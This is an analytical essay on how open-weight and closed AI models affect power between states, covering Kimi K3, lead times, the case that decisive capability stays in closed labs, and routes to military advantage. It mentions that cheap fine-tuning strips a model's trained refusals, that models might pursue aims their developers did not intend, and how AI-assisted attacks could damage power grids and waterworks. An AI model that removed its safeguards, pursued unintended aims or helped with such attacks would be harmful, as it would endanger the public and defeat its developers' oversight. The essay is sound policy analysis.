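# Open-weight AI models, closed labs and the balance of power between states

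## Open-weight and closed models, and what is at stake between states

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best systems on servers they control. Those systems form the frontier, which here means the most capable models at a given time, including those not yet available outside their developer.

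Governments care whether a model is open-weight or closed because the same model can write software, look for security flaws and sort intelligence, and because an open-weight model becomes available in every country on the day it is published. Some people think strong open-weight models shift the balance of power between states, while others think the highest stakes remain with the few companies at the frontier, whatever anyone else publishes.

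### What a developer gives up by publishing

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a large language model as an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the system predicts text well. Training requires a lot of money and many chips, and it produces a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without permission, or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning).

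With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, that it and Microsoft had caught several states' hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without ever coming into contact with the company. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report on open models, cites the case but also notes that these hackers used closed models when open ones were available.

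Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses that control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can copy and share the files indefinitely, so the developer cannot recall them, and that a user can remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning at little cost. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that users can also keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it. The licence still applies, but it restrains only users who fear a lawsuit. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Chinese military users allegedly adopted Meta's models even though Meta's terms forbade military use.

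The developer still decides what goes into the model before release. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cybersecurity data from the training of its newest model, as Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported.

Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, although politicians and companies often use the terms interchangeably. Open source in the full sense requires enough code and information about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, and found that none supplied the required account of its data. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. By contrast, NVIDIA (2026), which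 hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3, lists the size, collection and labelling of that model's training data as undisclosed.

A foreign user can therefore run the model but cannot reproduce it, and must wait for the publisher to release the next version. The user also cannot fully examine what it has installed, which is why James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, advised caution in Scientific American. The licence may carry commercial conditions too. A company that sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

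### Who publishes and who does not

The practice started outside China. Meta helped popularise it with its Llama models in 2023, and DeepSeek drew the world's attention to Chinese open-weight models with R1 in January 2025. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, then the strongest American open-weight model, though the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), placed it behind both DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Google releases the Gemma family. The largest Gemma 4 model tested in *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, has 31 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. OpenAI and Google offer their most capable systems only through services they control.

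Chinese companies had practical reasons to release their models' weights. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay in a newsletter that follows open models, attributes the choice to the need for adoption, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also points to the shortage of chips under the US export controls that began in 2022. A company that cannot serve all its customers can let others run its models on their own hardware. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

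Whether a company publishes its models' weights therefore depends at least as much on its commercial position as on its nationality, and companies have switched in both directions. Alibaba long sold its largest models only as a service, then announced in July 2026 that it would publish the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. In November it released Qwen4-Max as a closed model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later Amazon published its first open-weight model.

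### Kimi K3, and what it takes to run it

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On release it ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer's own figures, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, put the model ahead of Fable 5 at finding information on the web (91.2 against 88.0 on BrowseComp) but behind it on long software projects (81.2 against 86.6 on FrontierSWE).

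The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them belong to 896 sub-networks, called experts, but each fragment of text passes through only 16, so the model uses about 104 billion parameters to process it. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded.

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but the files take up about 1.56 terabytes and running the model takes specialised chips called accelerators. Moonshot recommends 64 or more of them because, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. Moonshot had set no minimum when Northflank, another cloud company, prepared its guide, and the model can run on far fewer chips. Lambda, which rents out computing power, served one copy from 16. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two servers of Nvidia's H200 chips for running the model with vLLM,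 a program for serving models. Nvidia lists eight of its newer GB300 chips as its test hardware.

Few private individuals can afford the eight to sixteen top-end chips needed to run one copy of a large open-weight model. A mid-sized company or a ministry easily can, as can a criminal group able to rent them under a false name. But a single copy is only a modest asset for a state. An intelligence service that wants ten thousand copies searching for flaws in foreign networks needs correspondingly more chips, and downloading the weights does not provide them.

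Smaller models further reduce the resources needed to run capable AI. Artificial Analysis' November *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gave 320 points to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters, and 341 to the top-scoring model, which is more than fifteen times as large.

That leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. It was still the strongest open-weight model by this measure on 3 December, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on public sale, and 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level about three months earlier.

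Other measures separate the open models less clearly. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, the original K3 scored 1488 and K3.1 Pro 1483 in late November, a difference within the margin of error, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top ten models on that list were all closed.

All these rankings cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos 5.2 falls between public and private. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards (measures that stop harmful use), and Anthropic sells it to organisations that pass its verification and, through a security product, to some enterprise customers.

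A disclosure on 5 December 2026 showed how much the private tier can matter. Anthropic and OpenAI said their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported. According to their joint statement, which Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reproduced in Greek, the companies had informed the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

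### Four different stakes

People who argue about open weights often have different losses in mind, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The most serious stake is the military balance between great powers, in practice the United States and China. The question is whether one side could gain a decisive capability, one that would let it impose an outcome on a rival state before the rival could match or counter it. A published model affects this balance only to the extent that it gives a great power something it could not otherwise get. The release of Kimi K3 therefore probably changed little between Washington and Beijing. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Beijing company, and the Chinese state hardly needed a public download to benefit from its work. The United States had stronger models at home. The effect could be different if an American lab published a model well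 ahead of anything in China.

Criminals and small states have no frontier lab and no prospect of building one, so downloading an open-weight model can let them carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, and no company can cut off their access. Governments and security agencies worry that capable models will make sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to automate, Mint reported. Such attacks could shut hospitals or drain banks without changing the balance of power between the great powers. A laboratory test in which an open-weight model breaks into a company's network is good evidence of this risk, but poor evidence that the same model could disarm a nuclear-armed state.

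Countries can also gradually become dependent on foreign models. A country whose firms and ministries build on a closed American model can lose access if the US government or the model's developer decides to cut it off. Nobody can take back an open-weight copy, but its users still rely on the publisher for improvements, and GZERO Media expects wide use of Chinese models to give Beijing technological influence abroad. Which country leads depends heavily on the measure. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese labs accounted for 73 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, and American labs for 19 per cent. But an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put American models' share of the app-download market at 81 per cent in the third quarter. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model,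 Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports both sets of figures.

Loss of commercial leadership is the risk that affects companies first. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5 were $10 and $50. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) nevertheless finds that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a discount substitute. That finding may be consistent with the price gap, since K3 was cheap compared with the most expensive model on the market but expensive compared with earlier Chinese models.

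Interconnects expects strong open models to cut closed labs' profit margins, leaving the labs less to reinvest and making investors more hesitant. Over some years, this would also affect the military balance between states, because labs use current revenue to fund future frontier models. Interests also differ among American companies. Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell computing power and chips for whatever model a customer prefers, joined more than 20 companies in asking the administration not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic declined to sign.

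The 2024 NTIA chapter already contained most of these concerns, but it was written when American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. It warned that rivals could build on the American models and so get around US chip controls. It also expressed the hope that the same models would win partners and let the United States set norms. The chapter said it was unknown how much open models added to a rival's military research.

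Since then the lead in open-weight models has passed to China, and with it much of the influence that NTIA had hoped for. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Washington has since debated banning open-weight models and, according to Mozilla, decided against it. The worry about chip controls has held up only in part. A published model does spare a rival the cost of training one, as NTIA feared, but the rival still needs a lot of hardware to use it on a large scale, as Kimi K3 shows. As long as the best American open-weight model scores below the best Chinese one, China also has less to gain from downloading American models than it had in 2024.

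## The argument that the highest stakes stay inside closed labs

According to the concentration argument, the highest national-security stakes stay inside closed labs because a decisive capability would appear there first. Someone who accepts this can agree that Kimi K3 hurts American companies' profits and helps criminals, and still think the military balance between the United States and China depends on models that outsiders cannot download.

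Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out much of the argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work on their own. If such a country had 100 million inhabitants, 10 million could work on weapons research, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on intelligence. Daniel Francis, the head of a company that sells AI to law enforcement, goes further in an essay in Palladium magazine (Francis, 2026). He argues that the state with the best AI will also build the best ships, fighter jets and drones, and that its advantage could become permanent.

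### Four premises

The argument needs four premises, and any of them could turn out to be false.

1. A decisive capability is possible. This is false if AI strengthens armed forces only gradually, or if a rival can always answer with something it already has, such as nuclear weapons.
2. The capability appears first at the frontier. This is false if it depends less on having the most capable model than on military data, large numbers of chips or a force that knows how to use AI.
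3. Closed American labs hold the frontier. This is false if a Chinese lab has the best model, publicly or in secret, or if an open-weight model takes the lead.
4. The holder can use the capability before others catch up. This is false if preparing to use it takes longer than the lead lasts, or if a rival steals the model.

The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance of being true.

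There are already reasons to doubt that having the best model is decisive. A January memorandum from the US Department of War (2026) lists two decades of operational data from combat among America's main advantages, and says that no other military can replicate it. AI companies do not own that data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats model capability as the most important front, but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and security services.

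America's lead at the frontier also depends on very few companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* placed the best models from SpaceXAI, Meta and Google below Kimi K3. Some Americans attribute such results to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* doubts that distillation alone explains such a narrow gap, and points to the talent and resources in Chinese labs. If Brookings is right, stopping distillation would slow those labs without securing the American lead.

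### Amodei's ranking of the threats

The four premises cover only where a decisive capability would be and whether its holder could use it. Calling that capability the highest stake also requires believing that a rival's military superiority would be worse than anything criminals or terrorists could do with a downloaded model. Amodei took that position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

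Amodei's primary concern is that authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, will build more powerful models than the United States has. They could then gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people more deeply. He called whether the models have open weights "irrelevant" to this danger. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army for drones and the Ministry of State Security for surveillance.

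His second-ranked concern was that people would misuse models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks openness does matter here, because developers give up control when they publish a model's weights. He still opposed the ban because he thought attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which in his view can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier but can't close the gap. And all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. He conceded that testing would work only if it were global and included China.

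Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from weaker competition. After it declined to sign the industry letter on open weights, which Google and OpenAI signed, critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

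That reply addresses the ban but not the conflict of interest, since controls on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His claim that China cannot build more powerful models without American chips therefore needs support from people who do not compete with Chinese labs.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the ranking itself. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether the state is aggressive. By that test, an American lead could also be dangerous to other states. The objection does not affect the four premises, because they concern where a decisive capability would appear, not whom it would threaten.

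### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a closed American lab develops a decisive capability and a rival matches it L months later. The holder needs C months (the conversion time) to turn access to the model into a usable military effect, so its usable window is L minus C months. If C is larger than L, the rival catches up before the holder can act.

If the lead is four to seven months, a conversion time of three months leaves a window of one to four months, and a conversion time of eighteen months leaves no window.

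| Lead (L), months | Window if C is 3 months | Window if C is 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | none |
| 7 | 4 | none |
| 12 | 9 | none |
| 24 | 21 | 6 |
| 36 | 33 | 18 |

Four to seven months is close to the lag that several writers assume for open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best of these models about six months behind the closed frontier. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, suggests that the gap may now be nearer five months, counted from when a leading lab finishes pre-training (the first main stage of training a model). China's own L could be shorter, because a Chinese lab has a model for some time before it publishes the weights.

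The people who worry most about a decisive lead tend to have a longer one in mind. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" and hoped that tighter policy could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. Amodei's essay compares two sides separated by a three-year gap to Second World War Marines and medieval swordsmen. That gap is five to nine times as long as a lead of four to seven months.

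Estimates of C are further apart. Anthropic's paper asserts that a regime can field a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone coordination in "weeks, not years". The Department of War's memorandum orders that the newest models reach its staff within 30 days of public release, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department made agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. But giving staff access is only the first step in conversion. The same memorandum allows six months to a first demonstration for the department's main military AI projects. If that were the whole conversion time, a lead of four to seven months would leave at most one month of advantage. The 30-day target also runs from public release, so a department that waited for the release would lose the months in which only the lab had the model.

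L minus C assumes that the rival can respond as soon as it has the same model. This is fairly realistic for a software flaw, which the rival can then find and start to repair. It is less realistic for a new missile, which the rival also has to build. If both sides needed 18 months to build it, the leader would still have its missile four to seven months earlier. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that such a head start would matter much in the near future. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gave the example of Americans discovering a new material a few months before Europeans, when production takes 24 months anyway.

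An important exception is a capability that lets its holder stop rivals from catching up, because then even a very short window is enough. If L is four months and C is three, the holder has one month. It does not have to win a war in that month if it can use the time to make L much longer.

Francis suggests two ways this could happen. A model that is very good at hacking might disrupt other states' training of their own models. Or AI systems might become better than human researchers at developing their successors (recursive self-improvement), so that the first country to reach this point moves further ahead with every generation. Leicht describes a slower process in which American labs use their best models to improve chips, data and software, reinvest the revenue, and deny competitors the same help. He notes that Anthropic already limits the use of Fable for research on frontier models.

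Models on the market do not yet show such a process. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds no sign that closed frontier models are pulling away from open-weight ones. But a lead growing inside the labs might not appear in that comparison until the companies released the models.

Chinese commentators also describe the US lead as a window. *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that Washington has given up on knocking China out of the race and now wants to keep its "window of advantage" for as long as possible.

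### Who gains when a lab publishes

When a Chinese lab publishes a model, Beijing gets little that it could not already obtain. According to Anthropic's paper, the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But for states and groups without a frontier lab, L drops to zero on the day of release.

Lawfare reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". But it points out that they are useless without other, far more expensive components, and compares the models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies once used to enter foreign telecoms markets. Astral Codex Ten adds that users cannot improve on a downloaded model, so a small state falls behind again when the next frontier model appears.

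The United States also gains something, because its agencies can download a published Chinese model and measure what it can do, which they could not do with a secret one.

If an American lab released the weights of a model ahead of anything in China, Beijing would get a capability it did not have, and Chinese labs could build on the weights. The United States would lose its lead in that capability, and its only remaining advantage would be in using the model faster or, with more chips, more widely.

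Older American models, weaker than the best Chinese ones, would give Beijing much less. The leading labs withhold even these, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute wants the labs to publish capable versions on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.

Both governments thus have a reason to allow the publication of models up to some level of capability and block it above that level. Özcan and colleagues describe this as a potential "tier-based" policy, under which states would protect their most advanced models as national-security assets. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that Beijing may now need to limit open releases. If it did, China's published models would become a poor guide to how capable its best ones are.

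### How much an open follower threatens

About a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Semafor argued that the model posed little risk to American labs or to national security. It was much worse than the top models at finding security vulnerabilities, and it used far more tokens than its American counterparts. Semafor compared benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. If that is right, benchmark scores understate the American lead, which supports the argument that the highest stakes stay inside closed labs.

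Semafor called this an early reading, though, and warned that future open-weight models could do serious damage. It thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and recommended preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model and use it without guardrails.

Leicht is concerned about how little time there would be to prepare under a proposal for allied countries to fund an open-weight lab that would stay about four months behind the Americans. He said this would put the United States "on a clock for every defensive operation", because every terrorist group and hostile state would have any dangerous capability four months after an American lab developed it. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese lab that publishes its models at a similar distance from the frontier.

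Amodei's "irrelevant" is harder to defend if it covers more than the contest between great powers. Suppose a closed model finds a new way to break into power stations, and American operators need six months to repair theirs. If a Chinese lab is four months behind, the stations are exposed for two months. They are exposed to Beijing if the lab keeps its weights private, and to anyone who can run the model if it publishes them.

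Astral Codex Ten is less worried about a similar lag. It regards six months as time for the closed labs to warn the public and plan a response, at least to the danger that an open-weight AI system itself turns against people. Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that a six-month gap once justified two months of restricted access, during which selected organisations could strengthen their security. If the gap is five months and starts when pre-training ends, part of the gap passes before the lab has a finished model to share.

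Leicht doubts that followers can stay only four months behind indefinitely, because they have less computing power and because they learn from frontier models they can see and use. As labs restrict more of their best models, followers will find it harder to know what to copy. That would give defenders more time, although people disagree about whether restriction leaves defenders better off overall.

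### Four places a decisive capability could appear

If a decisive capability appears in a closed American lab, the concentration argument is correct. The most urgent questions are then whether the lab can protect the model from theft, whether the US government can use it in time, and who decides what to do with it. Chinese open-weight models would matter in this case mainly by cutting the revenue that pays for frontier research. Francis proposes that the government pay to train new models if necessary.

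Weaker open-weight models could still do a lot of harm in the meantime. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises a well-known forecasting scenario for leaving them out. In one version of that scenario, the public gets superintelligent AI in mid-2028, but there is no mention of what people have been doing with open models until then.

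Amodei's worst case is a secret Chinese programme. The highest stakes would again be inside a closed lab, but a Chinese one, and restricting open weights would not help the United States. Controls on chips might help, since such a programme would need many of them, and so might good intelligence about what Chinese labs have not published. Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model "may" be of this kind, but gave no evidence that one exists. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's paper, a Chinese lab reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview first, which gives the Communist Party the first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks.

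The capability could also appear first in an open-weight model, which would make the concentration argument wrong. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* says future open-weight releases could overtake the closed frontier. Every state would then get the model at almost the same time, and the advantage would go to whoever could use it fastest. The number of chips would matter too. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* already calls computing power the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity. Governments would have a strong reason to examine models before publication. The developer would still have the model to itself for a while. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights.

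Finally, a decisive capability may never appear. Open-weight models could then matter more to relations between states than anything the closed labs keep private, because the remaining stakes would be crime, commercial leadership and dependence on foreign technology. Rogin and Frankel warn in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Beijing could gain influence over software that governments, militaries, hospitals and banks use for decades. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told them that the United States could not lead in AI with only the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and had to lead in open models as well.

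## How an AI capability could become military power, and whether it could be decisive

No state is yet known to have used AI to defeat an equal, so the claim that AI could be decisive rests mostly on reasoning about how that might happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom thought one project could gain such a lead if machine intelligence went from roughly human to far beyond human within days or weeks, because even a rival only a few months behind could not catch up in time. If the change took many years, he thought several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

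A capability can also be decisive on a smaller scale. A state that could blind a rival's air defences for two weeks might win a war over an island without gaining power over the rival's capital. A similar distinction appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy.

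### Cyber disruption of a whole country

An attack on this scale needs a model that is good at finding software flaws, enough chips to run many copies of it, and detailed knowledge of the networks that run the target country's power, water and communications. The model finds a flaw and writes a program that exploits it. The attacker then has to get inside each network, stay there unnoticed, and trigger the damage in all of them at a chosen moment.

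Hendrycks and colleagues describe how parts of such an attack could work. Hijacked digital thermostats could switch on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers that can take years to replace. At a waterworks, false sensor readings could hide a dangerous mixture from the operators. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage because operators often leave infrastructure software unpatched for years, because the machines have to run continuously or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

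An attacker could break into many systems without paralysing a country. Utilities use different equipment, so a flaw that gives access to one control room may be useless in another. A routine update can shut the attacker out overnight, and nobody can rehearse the full attack on the real target. An attacker who expects to black out 90 per cent of a country may manage only 30. The rival would also keep its nuclear weapons, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues class a cyberweapon of this kind as subnuclear. Its leaders might mistake a nationwide blackout for the first stage of a nuclear strike.

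In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) imagines a cyberweapon that rewrites itself and breaks into defended military command systems. Such a weapon would come much closer to a strategic monopoly, but he gives no evidence that one is near. He also cites a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations. The agency already has target lists and access to foreign networks, so it can use a better model quickly. A small state that downloads an equally good open-weight model would still have to identify targets and gain access to their networks.

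Cyber disruption therefore looks most useful alongside a conventional operation. Two weeks of confusion in ports and railways could stop reinforcements from reaching a battlefield in time, even if everything works again in the third week.

### Automated AI research

A lab can also use its best model to build a better one. Francis thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could make a short lead grow. The lab needs chips to run the model and more chips for experiments, and it gets a stronger model sooner than human researchers could have built one.

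Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. They think a state that moved faster than its rivals could gain technological dominance this way, even without a sudden explosion of intelligence.

The labs' own figures suggest that the first steps are under way. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with staff in more than 90 per cent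 of the work, but Anthropic found no work at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by much. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration. OpenAI has built what it calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full AI researcher by March 2028, but expects overall progress to lag behind its researchers' measured use of such tools because research has many other bottlenecks.

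Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's conclusion that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the process would sustain itself. By this they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Automating all research would not be enough, because each new idea might be harder to find than the last. In their model, the outcome depends on three quantities:

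- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable;
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

If the product of the three is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is less than 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

The economists set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The second then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

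Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

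The margin could be smaller than it looks, because one estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without better data from the labs, we cannot tell whether the loop is safely below the threshold or close to it.

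A self-sustaining loop might still not secure an American lead. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a lab that uses one model to train a second, and the second to train a third. A competitor that gets hold of the third model can use it to train a fourth and take the lead without having paid for the earlier ones. To prevent this, the lab would have to stop competitors from using its best model for research, and Whitfill asks how it could do so, legally or technically.

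One answer is to keep the model inside the company. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was that a public release would help competitors, followed by the shortage of chips. Ten saw pressure to release such systems, because labs need revenue and have to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons than of how common each view is among researchers.

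If a lab instead published the weights of a model that could automate research, every state with enough chips could start with the same model. Through this route, the release could change the balance between great powers more than open-weight chatbots or hacking tools could.

### Faster weapons design

AI could shorten the search for a better explosive, engine or radar. Engineers would give it test data, simulation software and a description of what they need, and it would return a design. Someone would then have to build a prototype, test it, set up a production line and train the people who will use it. These steps would take time even with the ten million AI weapons researchers that Amodei imagines.

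Suppose a missile takes ten years from first idea to deployment, three for design and seven for testing, production and training. If an AI finished the design in a day, the missile would still take seven years to enter service. To save much more time, the AI would have to replace physical tests with accurate simulations. These need measurements, and armed forces with long experience of combat and testing have more measurements to use.

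Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. They suggest that computational chemistry could produce breakthroughs in new materials while messier fields progress slowly. Weapons involve both kinds of work. A simulation may identify a new alloy in an afternoon, but a shipyard still has to build the submarine that uses it.

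Updating the software on weapons already in service is quicker than building new ones. A drone force can install a program that resists jamming or recognises targets better. If it has 100,000 suitable drones, one good update could matter more than ten drones of a superior design. The advantage may not last long, since the other side can change its jamming, capture a drone or copy the tactic. Open-weight models suit this work because engineers can shrink them, train them for one task and run them on board.

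### Threats to nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might take that ability away. It could locate a rival's submarines or all of its mobile missile launchers. It could improve missile defence enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Or it could generate deceptions so elaborate that the rival's commanders no longer knew whether an attack was under way.

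The first two depend on sensors as much as on the model. AI can pick out a faint pattern in sonar recordings or satellite images, but only if ships, seabed microphones or satellites have collected them. The attacker must then keep track of every target until its weapons arrive, but submarines move, and launchers can hide in tunnels or among decoys.

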